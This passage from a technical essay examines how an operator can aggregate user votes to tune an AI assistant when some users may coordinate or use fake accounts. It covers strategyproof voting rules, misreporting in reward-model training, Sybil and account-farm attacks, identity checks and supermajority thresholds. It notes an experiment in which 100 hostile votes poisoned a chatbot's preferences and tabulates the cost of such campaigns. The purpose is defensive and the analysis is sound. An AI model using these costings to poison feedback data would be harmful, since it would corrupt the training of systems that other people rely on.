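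A per-user cap would change the most striking part of the result, that one person was enough. If each account could contribute at most five votes to a training round, 100 hostile votes would take 20 accounts. If the operator combined all of a user's votes into one clipped gradient, as in the user-level method described earlier, 100 votes from one account would change the model no more than a single contribution at the clipping limit. The drawback is that most votes from honest people who give a lot of feedback would also count for little.

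The cap would not reduce the combined effect of votes from different accounts. Twenty accounts with five votes each could submit the same 100 examples, and if the number of votes matters more than their share, a growing user base would not dilute them. An operator who expresses the cap as a percentage, such as 0.01% of the feedback per account, would overlook this. With ten million votes in a training round, that rule allows one account 1,000 votes, ten times as many as the hostile user needed in the false news experiment. With a fixed limit of five votes per account, supplying 100 votes would take at least 20 accounts however large the service became.

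## Choosing a rule under which lying together does not pay

A fixed limit of five votes per account forces a campaign to find more accounts, but its members can still use those votes to misreport what they want. Some rules remove the benefit of misreporting, even for people who plan it together. Under such a rule, an association can still persuade its members to take part, but gains nothing by telling them what to enter.

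### What counts as a joint gain

Group strategyproofness, the standard that no coalition can gain by misreporting, comes in a weak and a strong version. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (Yu, 2026) uses the weak version, which rules out only lies that leave every member strictly better off. The strong version also rules out lies that help some members and leave the rest as well off as before.

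Majority voting between two options meets the weak definition but fails the strong one. People who want "yes" already vote "yes", so a coalition whose members all want it can't gain by lying. But a user with no preference can vote "yes" as a favour to a friend and change the result, which helps the friend and leaves the user no worse off. This failure matters because a campaign may consist of one keen sponsor and 999 helpers who don't mind either way.

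### Why most voting rules reward lying

With three or more options, most voting rules fail even the weak version. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers rules that let voters submit any ranking and can elect any of the options. If no voter can ever gain by lying alone under such a rule, the rule must be a dictatorship, which always elects one fixed voter's favourite.

The theorem assumes that voters may hold any preferences. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) surveys patterns in preferences that offer a way around the theorem. One of the mildest restrictions is that some option, called the Condorcet winner, beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote.

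A rule that elects the Condorcet winner resists groups as well as individuals. Suppose option a wins when everyone is honest, and all members of a coalition prefer b. A majority of voters prefers a to b, and none of them belongs to the coalition, so a still beats b whatever rankings the coalition submits. But false rankings can create a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The operator then needs a fallback rule, which may elect b and so give the coalition what it wanted.

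### The median on a single scale

A stronger and more useful assumption is that preferences are *single-peaked*. The options lie on a scale, each person has a favourite point, and satisfaction falls as the result moves away from that point in either direction. In the running example, a user who wants 0.2 would then prefer 0.4 to 0.6, and 0 to −0.5.

If preferences have this shape, the median is group strategyproof even in the strong sense. Suppose honest answers give the median m, and a coalition's lies raise it. The median can rise only if fewer answers are at or below m than before, so at least one member whose honest answer was m or less must have entered a number above m. That member wanted m or less, so the higher median leaves them worse off. The same argument in reverse covers lies that lower the median.

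With an even number of answers, an operator should always take the lower of the two middle answers, or always the higher. Averaging the two lets users gain by lying again. If two users want 0 and 0.4, their honest answers average 0.2, but the second user can report 0.8 and get 0.4.

The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that on a single-peaked scale, every rule that resists individual liars also resists groups that lie together. He also described all the rules that do so while treating everyone equally and never choosing a result that everyone would agree to change. Each takes the median of the n real answers together with n − 1 fixed extra answers, often called *phantom voters*. With half the phantoms at each end of the scale, the result is the ordinary median, and other splits between the two ends give other quantiles.

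Elkind and colleagues explain that evenly spaced phantoms give a rule that approximates the average. On the scale from −1 to 1, this rule is the same as Tournesol's regularized median with L = 1/n, because the spring in that median acts like evenly spaced extra votes. If k accounts change their answers, they can move the result by at most 2k/n, the same limit as for the clipped average, but unlike the average, the rule gives a coalition no reason to lie.

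Because L is so small, the result also can't jump between two camps, as the ordinary median did earlier. The drawback is again that the rule pulls the result towards the middle of the scale, from −0.1 to about −0.08 when honest opinion forms one cluster. For a single setting on a contested question, this rule looks better than either the average or the ordinary median.

All of this depends on single-peaked preferences. Some users might want an assistant that either gives its opinions freely or never gives them, and rank anything in between last. These users may gain by lying. An operator can check for such preferences by asking a sample of users to rank several settings, then running Elkind and colleagues' fast algorithm to test whether the rankings fit a single scale.

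### Participants who rate many items

Participants often supply several numbers each, and taking the median of all the numbers rewards lying again. Suppose one user gives the ratings 0, 0 and 1, another gives 1 and 1, and each wants the result to be close to their own ratings. The median of all five is 1. The first user prefers 0 and can get it by changing their 1 to a 0.

*Strategyproof Learning with Advice* (Balkanski and Zhu, 2024) describes a group strategyproof rule that Dekel and colleagues designed for this case. The rule replaces each of a person's ratings with that person's median, then takes the median of all the resulting ratings. It already turns the first user's ratings into three zeros, so lying would gain nothing more.

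The result, 0, has a total error of 3, compared with 2 for the best possible choice. In general, the rule's error is at most three times the minimum, and no strategyproof rule without randomness can guarantee a smaller factor. A participant with more ratings still has more influence, so the operator also needs to limit ratings per account.

Balkanski and Zhu extend the rule for an operator who already has an estimate of the right answer, perhaps from a survey. The extended rule counts the estimate as a block of extra votes. At one setting, the error is at most 1.5 times the minimum if the estimate is perfect and at most nine times the minimum if it is worthless. They prove that this version resists individual liars.

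### When resisting one liar is enough

Moulin's equivalence is convenient because checking a rule against one liar is much easier than checking it against every possible coalition. *Individual versus group strategy-proofness* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2010) looks for conditions on preferences under which the equivalence holds for every rule. The main one is called *sequential inclusion*.

Roughly, for any two outcomes y and z, any group of people who prefer y to z must include someone whose tastes are a safe guide for the others. If this person likes an outcome at least as much as y, then all the others prefer that outcome to z.

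To see why this is enough, suppose that honesty leads to z, but a coalition can lie to get y, which all its members prefer. Now suppose the member with the safe tastes becomes honest again. Under this rule no one gains by lying alone, so the new outcome is at least as good for that member as y, and everyone in the coalition therefore still prefers it to z. The same step applies to the remaining liars, one at a time. When the last one becomes honest, that person must still prefer the outcome to z, which is a contradiction because everyone is now honest and the outcome is z.

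The equivalence holds for single-peaked preferences and, as Barberà and colleagues note, for *single-dipped* ones. With single-dipped preferences, each person has a least favourite point and wants the result as far from it as possible, as people may when choosing the site of a polluting factory. The equivalence also holds whenever there are only three outcomes and nobody is indifferent between any of them, but without some restriction on preferences, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves hardly any rules to choose from.

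In *Group Strategy-Proofness in private good economies*, the same three economists trace a similar equivalence in matching, auctions and cost sharing to a common structure. Arribillaga, Masso and Neme (2025) prove another equivalence, that any rule that is *obviously strategyproof* for individuals is also obviously strategyproof for groups. Under such a rule, whenever a participant has to choose, the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of a lie.

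### Several questions at once

The equivalence no longer holds when people decide several questions together. Suppose three people set three dials, each between 0 and 1, that control how readily an assistant discusses elections, religion and drug policy. Their ideal settings are (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). The median on each dial is 0, so the result is (0,0,0), which is 1 away from each person's ideal.

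If all three instead report (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), that becomes the result. Its distance from each ideal is

√((2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²) ≈ 0.82,

so all three gain. None of them could have gained alone, because each dial uses a median and resists individual liars. The safe-guide condition fails here because each person's favourite outcome is worse for the other two than (0,0,0).

This lie helps only people who mind one large miss more than several small ones. For someone who adds up the three misses, the lie raises the total from 1 to 4/3. But with more participants, a coalition can gain by trading votes even under that measure.

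Suppose five people vote yes or no on three principles. The first wants principles 1 and 2, the second wants 2 and 3, and the third wants 1 and 3. The other two want none. With honest votes, every principle fails by three votes to two, and each of the first three agrees with only one of the three results. If those three vote yes on everything, every principle passes, and each of them agrees with two results.

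The result is the same if each person represents an association with 20,000 of the 100,000 accounts. A company that puts 50 principles to separate votes creates many opportunities for such trades.

### Asking for a range

Even asking for the two ends of a single range can cause this problem. For example, a company might ask users for the lowest and highest settings they would accept, then take the median of the lower ends and the median of the upper ends.

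Suppose one user wants the range from 0 to 0.6, another wants 0.4 to 1, and a third wants 0 to 1. Taking the median of each endpoint gives 0 to 1. If the first two users both report 0.2 to 0.8, they get that range, and each misses by 0.2 at both ends instead of by 0.4 at one end. Both are better off if they mind one miss of 0.4 more than two of 0.2, but the third user is worse off.

Yu proves that no cleverer rule solves this. The proof assumes that rules use only people's favourite ranges and that people like a range more as its ends move towards those of their favourite. With an odd number of participants, the median range is the only rule that resists individual liars, treats everyone equally and is *efficient* (no other range would help someone without hurting anyone else). With an even number, no rule has all three properties.

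With two or more participants, no rule can be group strategyproof, meaning that it resists lying by groups as well as individuals, while also being efficient and treating everyone equally. Yu uses the weak definition of group strategyproofness, so the impossibility also holds under the strong one. The only rules that treat everyone equally and resist groups keep one end of the range fixed. For example, a company could set the upper limit itself and let users decide only the lower one. This gives up efficiency, but it stops coalitions from gaining by trading one end against the other.

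### Training a model from human preferences

Reward models combine many questions in a similar way, because they learn how much people value each feature of a response. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a small example of how this rewards lying. Suppose the features are detail and warmth. Response A scores 1/2 on both, while response B scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warmth. One labeler cares only about detail and the other only about warmth.

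A method that maximizes total satisfaction chooses A, which has a total of 1 against B's 3/4. But if the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's total falls to 1/2 and the method chooses B. The labeler's own satisfaction rises from 1/2 to 3/4. In a similar example, the same lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to help the least satisfied labeler.

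Requiring exact strategyproofness can make the result much worse here. The 1/m limit mentioned earlier, which follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, is only 1% for 100 labelers, and collecting more data can't remove this worst case.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose an approximate method, the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*. For each labeler, it computes a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the set of feature weights that best explains that labeler's choices, along with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight for each feature and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

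The guarantee needs several assumptions. Each labeler's satisfaction must be a weighted sum of known features, their choices must follow a standard statistical model, and the system must be able to adjust each feature independently of the others. Under these conditions, a labeler's gain from lying is at most about

constant × κ × √(d/s),

where d is the number of features and s is the number of comparisons per labeler. The factor κ is larger when a labeler's examples cover the model's possible behaviours poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain.

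A company may find the data requirement harder to meet than the assumptions. Part of the method's error is proportional to m√(d/s), where m is the number of labelers. If the company doubles the number of labelers, it needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep that part from growing. A small panel of hired labelers might meet this requirement, but a public service whose users each give a few ratings falls far short of it.

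Kleine Buening and colleagues define strategyproofness for one labeler who lies while everyone else's data stays the same, so the guarantee doesn't extend to coalitions. This restriction matters because labelers can trade votes. Suppose the system has the exact value of every reported weight and can set each of three features anywhere from −1 to 1. The method then sets each feature to the end that the median labeler prefers, which amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature.

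The five voters from the earlier example can be labelers with weights of 1 for features they want and −1 for features they don't. The three traders each have a satisfaction of −1 when everyone is honest and 1 after the trade. The other two labelers each fall from 3 to −3, and total satisfaction falls from 3 to −3. So even with unlimited data, a coalition can gain a lot by lying under a method that is exactly strategyproof for individuals.

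### Weaker standards

Full group strategyproofness is rarely available, so an operator may have to settle for a weaker standard. One option is to accept that people will vote tactically and ask what outcomes result. In a *strong equilibrium*, no coalition can make all its members better off by changing its votes while everyone else's votes stay the same.

Voters can gain by lying under plurality voting, but with an odd number of voters and no ties in preference, it has a strong equilibrium whenever a Condorcet winner exists. Suppose everyone votes for that option, including people who prefer another. The voters who prefer any particular alternative are a minority, so they can't elect it by switching their votes. Any other winner is unstable, because a majority prefers the Condorcet winner and can elect it. The outcome is reasonable, but the company can no longer tell from the votes what people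 want, which is a serious drawback if it also uses them as training data.

A *coalition-proof equilibrium* is less demanding because it only has to withstand self-enforcing deals. A deal is not self-enforcing if some of its members could profit by breaking it with a side deal that is itself self-enforcing.

The vote trade among five people fails this test. Once the other two traders have promised to vote yes on everything, the first can defeat principle 3 by voting no, and then agrees with all three results. The others can reason the same way, so a trade that depends on trust may well collapse.

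Whether an operator can rely on members to break their bargain depends on whether they can see each other's ratings. If ballots are secret, nobody can check who kept the bargain. If accounts publish their ratings, or members can send the organizer a screenshot, the organizer can punish defectors. A firm that owns all the accounts doesn't have to worry about defectors, because it controls every rating.

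A rule can also protect only against coalitions up to a certain size and tolerate small gains from lying. Leung and Lui (2012), in *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness*, do this using the natural uncertainty about honest people's votes. A coalition that doesn't know how others will vote can't tell whether its lies will change the result, much as if the operator had added noise.

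They express this uncertainty with a version of differential privacy. If satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, a coalition of r members can gain on average at most

r × (ε + 2δ)

per member. The guarantee also tolerates a certain number of other participants who lie in arbitrary ways. As with ordinary group privacy, the possible gain grows in proportion to the coalition's size.

For plurality voting among n voters, where each candidate can expect at least a fixed share of the votes, Leung and Lui show that a coalition of about n^(1/5) members can gain at most about n^(−1/5). With 100,000 voters, and ignoring constant factors, a coalition of ten can therefore gain at most 0.1. With the same ε of about 0.01, the limit for a coalition of 1,000 is 10, which is useless because satisfaction can't exceed 1.

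The rule needs no added noise and always elects the candidate with the most votes. But the proof assumes that honest voters decide independently and that the coalition can't see their votes. Publishing a running tally would undermine the second assumption, so an operator who relies on this guarantee should keep the count secret until voting ends.

Leung and Lui also suggest checking a few participants' reports, so that the risk of being caught outweighs the small gain from lying. They have in mind facts such as income, age or address, but an operator can't check in the same way whether a user really wants a more opinionated assistant.

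### Sincere blocs, payments and fake accounts

Group strategyproofness protects against false reports, but a large bloc may not need to lie to get its way. When a sincere majority sets the median, the rule is working as intended. An operator who thinks such a bloc should have less power needs a different justification and a different rule.

Payments can also defeat a group strategyproof rule, because the definition covers only how much members like the result, not what they pay each other. Suppose five users want 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1, so the median is 0.2. If the middle user enters 0.9 instead, the median becomes 0.9. That user loses 0.7, while the two users who wanted 0.9 and 1 gain 0.7 each. If each of those two pays the middle user something worth 0.5, all three are better off.

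A rule can resist such deals only if lying cannot raise the coalition's *combined* satisfaction, and the median does not meet this condition. Making each vote less powerful at least raises the sponsor's costs. With 100,000 accounts and evenly spaced phantoms, one bribed account moves the result by at most 0.00002, so the sponsor has to pay many people to shift it much.

The proof for the median does not cover fake accounts. It relies on a member who dislikes the new result and refuses to help, but a fake account has no preferences of its own. A firm that wants 1 can enter 1 from all its 1,000 accounts without misreporting its wishes. The 2k/n limit still applies to these accounts because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives, but the operator has to know how large k might be.

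## Checking that each account belongs to a different person

An influence cap limits what one account can do, so anyone who can buy accounts can buy influence at a known rate. The cap then works like a price list:

cost of a campaign = price of one account × number of accounts needed.

Suppose an account that requires no identity check costs 50 cents, a hypothetical price. The 1,000 accounts in the running example then cost $500 and raise the average from −0.1 to −0.089. For larger goals, if n honest accounts average m and a firm adds accounts that all enter 1, bringing the average to a target t takes

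n(t − m)/(1 − t)

accounts. The table gives the cost of several goals at 50 cents an account and at $30, a hypothetical price for an account whose holder had to pass an identity check. It assumes 100,000 honest participants.

| Goal | Accounts needed | At $0.50 each | At $30 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the average by 0.011 | 1,000 | $500 | $30,000 |
| Overturn a 52–48 vote | just over 4,000 | $2,000 | $120,000 |
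| Bring the average above zero | just over 10,000 | $5,000 | $300,000 |
| Bring the average to 0.5 | 120,000 | $60,000 | $3.6 million |
| Cast 100 votes on a chatbot's answers, at most five per account | 20 | $10 | $600 |

The last row refers to the earlier experiment in which 100 hostile votes made a small chatbot prefer false news in multiple-choice tests. Cutting the limit from five votes per account to one would raise the cost of those 100 votes only from $10 to $50. A firm can also reuse its accounts. If 1,000 accounts survive long enough to vote on 50 proposed principles, all 1,000 together cost $10 per principle.

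Real accounts are easy to buy. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* (2026) reports that websites openly selling them have expanded steadily since December 2024, and attributes this to email providers' weak fraud prevention. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year in 2022. It also reports that bots submitted nearly 18 million comments when the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on net neutrality in 2017.

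An operator could charge for accounts, but honest users would have to pay too, and a fee that is trivial for a firm may deter many of them. A better check would make a person's second account much harder to get than the first.

### Why a system can't detect Sybil accounts by itself

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether a computer on a network can tell how many separate parties it is dealing with if it sees only their messages. Without a trusted authority, it can either test each account directly or let accounts it has already accepted vouch for new ones.

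A direct test has to require something that one party can't easily supply twice, such as computing power. Each account might have to solve a puzzle that takes a cheap phone a minute. A firm with the computing power of 1,000 such phones can then pass as 1,000 participants. In general, the number of accounts an attacker can present is its resources divided by those of the weakest participant the system is meant to admit. A harder puzzle lowers that number only by shutting out people with weak devices.

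The system also has to test all accounts at the same time. Otherwise even a single phone can solve one puzzle after another and open any number of accounts.

Vouching has similar problems. If five accepted accounts are enough to admit a new one, five colluding accounts can admit as many fakes as they like. Douceur also proved that an attacker with no more resources than an ordinary participant can get honest users to vouch for multiple identities if those users run their checks at different times. The attacker presents one identity to five users, then uses the same resources to present another identity to the next five. With 100,000 honest users, the attacker can create 20,000 identities, each vouched for by five honest users.

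A system without an authority is therefore safe only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone at once, and the number of participants who must vouch for an identity exceeds the number of dishonest ones. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for large systems. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that many later papers recommend certification by an authority, even though Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each party gets only one certificate.

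Some systems implicitly depend on an authority. Douceur gives the example of a storage network that identified computers by their internet addresses and so relied on the organization that allocates those addresses. A sign-up form that asks for a phone number similarly relies on phone companies, but Adler and colleagues point out that tools for acquiring virtual numbers have made this a weak check.

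People are easier to count than computers because each person has only one body. The methods below all use this fact, some very indirectly.

### Government documents

A company can ask for a passport or identity card and refuse any document it has seen before. This check proves that a government once recorded a person with those details, and that whoever opened the account had the document or a convincing copy.

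The strength of the proof depends on how the company reads the document. Many passports contain a chip with cryptographically signed data, which lets holders prove remotely that they have the original. US identity cards often have no equivalent, so companies ask for a photo or video that software can fake. NASCUS's *Dark Web Identity Trading in Cheap ‘Full Identity Packs’ Undermine Biometric Security* (2026) reports that criminals can buy a high-resolution scan of someone's ID with a matching selfie for the price of a takeaway meal, and that camera-emulation software can now defeat checks that require live video. Such a check may be much closer to the 50-cent column in the table above than to the $30 one.

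Even genuine documents don't correspond exactly to people. Someone with two nationalities may hold two passports, so an operator who accepts documents from many countries needs some way to tell when two documents belong to the same person.

About 850 million people have no official identification, according to Adler and colleagues, and refugees may struggle to get or keep it. Checking documents also reveals more personal information than any other method here, usually a legal name, a date of birth and a photograph. An operator who collects these along with people's views on contested questions holds a very sensitive database, and this will probably keep some honest users away.

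### Iris scans

The best-known biometric system is World, formerly Worldcoin, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded. Its users visit an Orb, a football-sized scanner. According to the company's description, quoted in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb photographs the eyes and face to confirm that a real human is present. It then turns the iris images into a code, checks that nobody has enrolled with that code before, and sends the encrypted images to the user's phone. When a service later requires proof, an app uses the phone's camera to compare the user with the encrypted record, as Nusca (2026) explains in *Banking on World's ‘proof of humanity’*.

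The scan proves that a person with these irises has not enrolled before. It does not prove who later controls the account.

A service that accepts the proof doesn't need the user's name, and Nusca reports that World keeps no central database of individuals and can't read the encrypted identities. But any system that recognizes a returning visitor has to keep something derived from the first scan. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, warn that leaked biometric data stays useful to attackers indefinitely because people can't change their irises. They also quote a prediction in World's white paper that determined attackers will fool or compromise some Orbs.

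World is large for a system of this type but small compared with the internet. Eightco, a company that holds World's cryptocurrency, said in a July announcement carried by AAP (2026) that more than 39 million people had joined and more than 18 million had verified at an Orb. Those verified users are about 0.2% of the world's population. The app became available in more than 150 countries in October, but the "Proof of Human" still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). An operator who required Orb verification today would exclude most users.

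People can hold a World ID without having proved that they are unique. In April 2025, 13.75 million of the 26.1 million World IDs belonged to accounts without an iris scan, according to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs*. Zoom, Tinder and DocuSign have adopted or tested World ID, and each company chooses the level of verification it requires, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). An influence cap per person needs the Orb level, which includes the iris scan, because the other levels don't establish that someone is unique.

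Governments in several countries have investigated World or restricted its data collection, arguing that it broke local law. Adler and colleagues note that some later lifted their restrictions, but in January 2025 Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks* still described legal challenges worldwide. An operator with users in many countries can't assume that every user will be able to enrol.

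A black market also appeared early. In 2023 a Chinese cryptocurrency outlet reported that people in China, where World did not operate, were buying iris scans from residents of Cambodia and Kenya for about $30 or less. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* adds that the outlet did not establish whether the scans were genuine or had worked. World denied a problem with iris scans but had detected several hundred cases of fraud. It told reporters that the main concern was the sale of verified World IDs through unofficial apps, according to CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges*. If so, the scanner had correctly verified that each ID came from a different person, but those people then sold their IDs.

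### Vouching by acquaintances

Some systems start with a few trusted members, checked in person or by another method, who can vouch for people they know. Once enough members have vouched for a newcomer, that person becomes a member and can vouch for others.

This is good evidence that a person exists, but weaker evidence that the person has only one account. Someone might join once through colleagues and again through a sports club, and neither group would notice. A small group of dishonest members can also admit any number of fake accounts, as Douceur's result on vouching shows. Adler and colleagues suggest looking for social connections that resemble those of known cheats, or adding a private profile picture that the system can compare with others. They expect the first method to make errors, and the second brings back the biometrics that members may have wanted to avoid.

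Vouching excludes people with few connections to existing members. People don't have to provide identity documents or biometric data, but vouching reveals who knows whom. For a political group in a hostile country, this information may be more dangerous than a list of names.

### Testing everyone at the same moment

Nobody can be in two places at once, so a system can ask everyone to prove their presence at the same time. This resembles Douceur's requirement that tests be simultaneous, except that the scarce resource is human attention instead of computing power.

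Idena, a blockchain project launched in August 2019, tested all its participants at the same time, every one to three weeks. Each participant had two minutes to solve six puzzles. A puzzle showed the same pictures in two orders, only one of which told a story that made sense. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate from anecdotes that exceptionally quick people could pass the test for two accounts, or very rarely three. That advantage is much smaller than the one a firm can have in computing power, which can easily be a thousand times that of a phone.

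The test reveals almost nothing about a person. It excludes anyone who can't be online at the right time, and Idena's ceremonies took place in the middle of the night in New Zealand. Picture puzzles also exclude many blind people. Participants have to return for every ceremony, which takes honest users more effort than a single visit to an Orb.

Bots did not break the puzzles during the study, which ran from 2019 to May 2022, but an operator should not expect picture puzzles to stop current AI models. In-person gatherings would avoid this problem, though they exclude far more people.

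### Personhood credentials

All of these methods tie the check to a particular system. Adler and colleagues propose separating the check from the use of its result, so that a service can count people without learning who they are. An issuer must give each person at most one *personhood credential*, and it must be impossible to link the credential's uses at different services, even if the issuer and the services share their records.

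One possible version works as follows.

1. The user passes an issuer's check, which may use any of the methods above.
2. The user's device creates a secret key and a matching public key, and the issuer adds the public key to a list of valid ones.
3. At sign-up, the device gives the service a *zero-knowledge proof* that it holds a secret key for some entry on the list. The proof does not show which entry.
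4. The device also computes a number, called a *nullifier*, from the credential and the name of the service.
5. The service stores the nullifier and refuses a second account with the same one.

The nullifier is always the same at one service and different at every other, so it exposes a second sign-up but can't be used to track the user across services. In the running example, the company would learn only that a new account belongs to someone with no other account there. British Columbia already issues a similar credential.

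The guarantee holds only within each issuer. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, because a single one would have too much power and could lock people out if it failed or turned hostile. But a person who qualifies with three issuers can open three accounts at a service that accepts all of them. In the running example, the maximum influence per person would rise from 0.00002 to 0.00006, and 1,000 people could hold 3,000 accounts. To get the cap per person, an operator has to multiply the cap per account by the number of issuers it accepts.

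A credential excludes different people depending on how its issuers check applicants. Tobin South, one of the paper's authors, points out in MIT's *How to prove humanity online* that visiting an enrolment site can be frightening or dangerous in some political environments. The issuer may also see documents or biometrics at enrolment, and a website can still track users by other means, such as their browser.

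The cryptography can't stop an issuer from secretly creating credentials for people who don't exist, and it can't show whether the person at the keyboard is the one who enrolled. Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits for the first problem, and short expiry dates or repeated checks for the second. They also warn of "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them over to bots. Limiting each credential to one account at least prevents a farm from using the same person to open many accounts.

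### How Idena's participants lost control of their accounts

Idena shows how such a farm can grow. Its ceremonies verified real people, and its designers tried to stop them from selling their accounts. The system locked 20% of each account's earnings as a deposit, and anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw the deposit and destroy the account. A buyer therefore couldn't trust the seller, who might have kept a copy of the key.

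Operators instead paid people to attend each ceremony, kept their secret keys, and collected the rewards. The median reward was $14 per ceremony, though it varied with the price of Idena's cryptocurrency. Ohlhaver and colleagues confirmed such operations in Indonesia, where they put the median wage at $0.72 an hour, and in Russia, where they put it at $2.18. In 2020 a Russian operator admitted to running an operation with more than 500 people, and an Indonesian operator later had over 1,400. Some operators gave participants modified software that hid the key. Idena put warnings on the puzzle pages, but they had little effect.

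By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40% of the accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. The estimate comes from payment records. All 31 of the largest pools of accounts showed signs that an outsider held the keys, such as many accounts making transactions at once or sending all their earnings to one address. Financial ties between some pools reduced the 31 to 23 separate operators. A cooperative whose members had knowingly handed over their keys could leave similar traces, as Ohlhaver and colleagues acknowledge, but they found almost none of the advertising or complaints that they would expect from a genuine service. (One of the study's three authors is a founder of Idena, and another holds its currency.)

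In the running example, these shares would give the three largest operators about 19,000 accounts in total, enough to move the average by up to 0.38, even with a different real person behind every account. If all 23 operators worked together, they could move the median to the 83rd percentile of the honest answers.

In Idena, the operators had much less power over votes than over money. From March 2021 they could run a whole pool on one computer, which saved them work, but the pool then had only one vote. Pools of more than 15 accounts eventually held about 61% of accounts and 2.4% of votes. The operators accepted this because they wanted the rewards, but a campaign that wants to steer a model would have no reason to give up votes to save work.

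Paying 1,000 people the Indonesian median wage for half an hour of work would cost $360, less than the $500 for the fake accounts in the first example. Recruiting and organizing them would add to this, perhaps by a lot. But an operator who introduces an identity check still shouldn't assume that the price of an account will rise to $30.

### A registry without identity checks

A recent registry for AI agents had no such check. ERC-8004 is a public standard that lets software agents register on a blockchain and lets others rate them, so that an agent can decide whether to deal with a stranger. It started in January 2026 and had more than 170,000 registered agents on three blockchains by mid-May. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating up to that point for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*

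The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but one person can have several blockchain addresses, so an owner can rate from a new one. The table shows the result.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of manipulating a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents whose displayed reputation they affected | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
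| Rated agents with no valid feedback once their ratings are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

At the median cost of a manipulation, 1,000 fake ratings would cost $55 on Ethereum and $2.70 on Base. The percentages are based on patterns of coordinated behaviour, so they may include some honest reviewers who happened to act alike and miss some careful fakes. Even so, an operator who counted these reviewers as independent people would be badly wrong on all three blockchains.

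Ethereum has the lowest share of affected agents, but the top 1% of addresses own 58.5% of its agents, and fewer than 3% of registration transactions created almost half of them. A cap per agent would let these owners multiply their influence by registering more agents. Adler and colleagues propose using personhood credentials, which could link an agent to a human owner without naming that person. The cap would then apply to the owner, however many agents the owner runs.

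### Real people who coordinate or sell their input

Even a perfect check would let through the association's 1,000 real members, who could still move the average by up to 0.02.

It would also do little against a sponsor who buys answers instead of accounts. Users who sell an answer keep their credentials, pass every repeated check, and enter the number themselves. They can send a screenshot if the sponsor wants evidence. Nobody hands over a key, so neither Idena's deposit nor a credential that expires every week would help.

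With a uniqueness check, the price list therefore measures how little a real user would accept for entering a number, instead of how cheaply a firm can open another account. Many users don't care how readily an assistant offers opinions, so that price could be a dollar or two. Some rented and purchased identities will get through any check, so the operator also needs rules that still work when a known share of accounts is false, and tests for coordinated behaviour. Later sections cover both.

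## Making decisions when some accounts are known to be fake

Suppose identity checks have removed most fake accounts, but a share s of the remaining accounts are fake and the operator doesn't know which ones. Rented accounts count as fake here because an organizer chooses their votes. An operator who knows an upper limit on s can still require more than a simple majority to ensure that any change that passes has the support of most honest voters.

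### The majority a change needs

Say that 10,000 of 100,000 accounts are fake and every account votes yes or no on a change to the assistant. In the worst case, all the fakes vote yes. The change has the support of most honest people only if it also gets more than 45,000 of the 90,000 honest votes, so it needs more than 55,000 votes in total. As a share of all votes, that is

s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2,

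or 55% when s is 10%. Put another way, "yes" has to lead "no" by more votes than there are fakes. A lower requirement would not be safe, because the fakes could meet it with the help of slightly less than half the honest voters.

*Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, 2019) defines a rule as *safe* if fake accounts can't change the status quo against the wishes of most honest voters, and *live* if honest voters can change it despite the fake accounts. A rule that never changes the status quo is perfectly safe, so a useful rule must also be live.

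Liveness is harder to achieve when the fakes vote no. All 55,000 "yes" votes then have to come from the 90,000 honest accounts, so about 61% of honest voters must agree. In general, if a fraction s of the accounts are fake, the required share of honest voters is (1 + s)/(2(1 − s)). This is 75% when a fifth of the accounts are fake and 100% when a third are. When a third or more are fake, the fakes can block a change that every honest voter wants.

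No other way of counting the votes gets around this limit. Suppose 34,000 accounts are fake and the result is 66,000 to 34,000 in favour. Every honest person may have voted yes and every fake account no. The tally would be the same if the 34,000 fake accounts and 32,000 honest people voted yes, while the other 34,000 honest people voted no. The change should pass in the first case and fail in the second, but the operator can't tell which one happened.

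To estimate s, Shahaf and colleagues suggest inspecting a random sample of accounts and adding a safety margin. If 50 of 500 sampled accounts are fake, s is probably between 7% and 13%, so a cautious operator would assume 13% and require 56.5%. But the inspector has to recognize the fakes. Many of the rented accounts in Idena had a real person behind them and would probably have passed inspection, so a sample can easily underestimate s.

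### Low turnout

The one-third limit applies to the votes cast, and a firm can have all its fakes vote every time. If only 20% of the 90,000 honest people vote, they cast 18,000 votes and the fakes cast 10,000, or about 36% of the total. A safe change then needs more than 19,000 of the 28,000 votes, which is more than all the honest votes combined.

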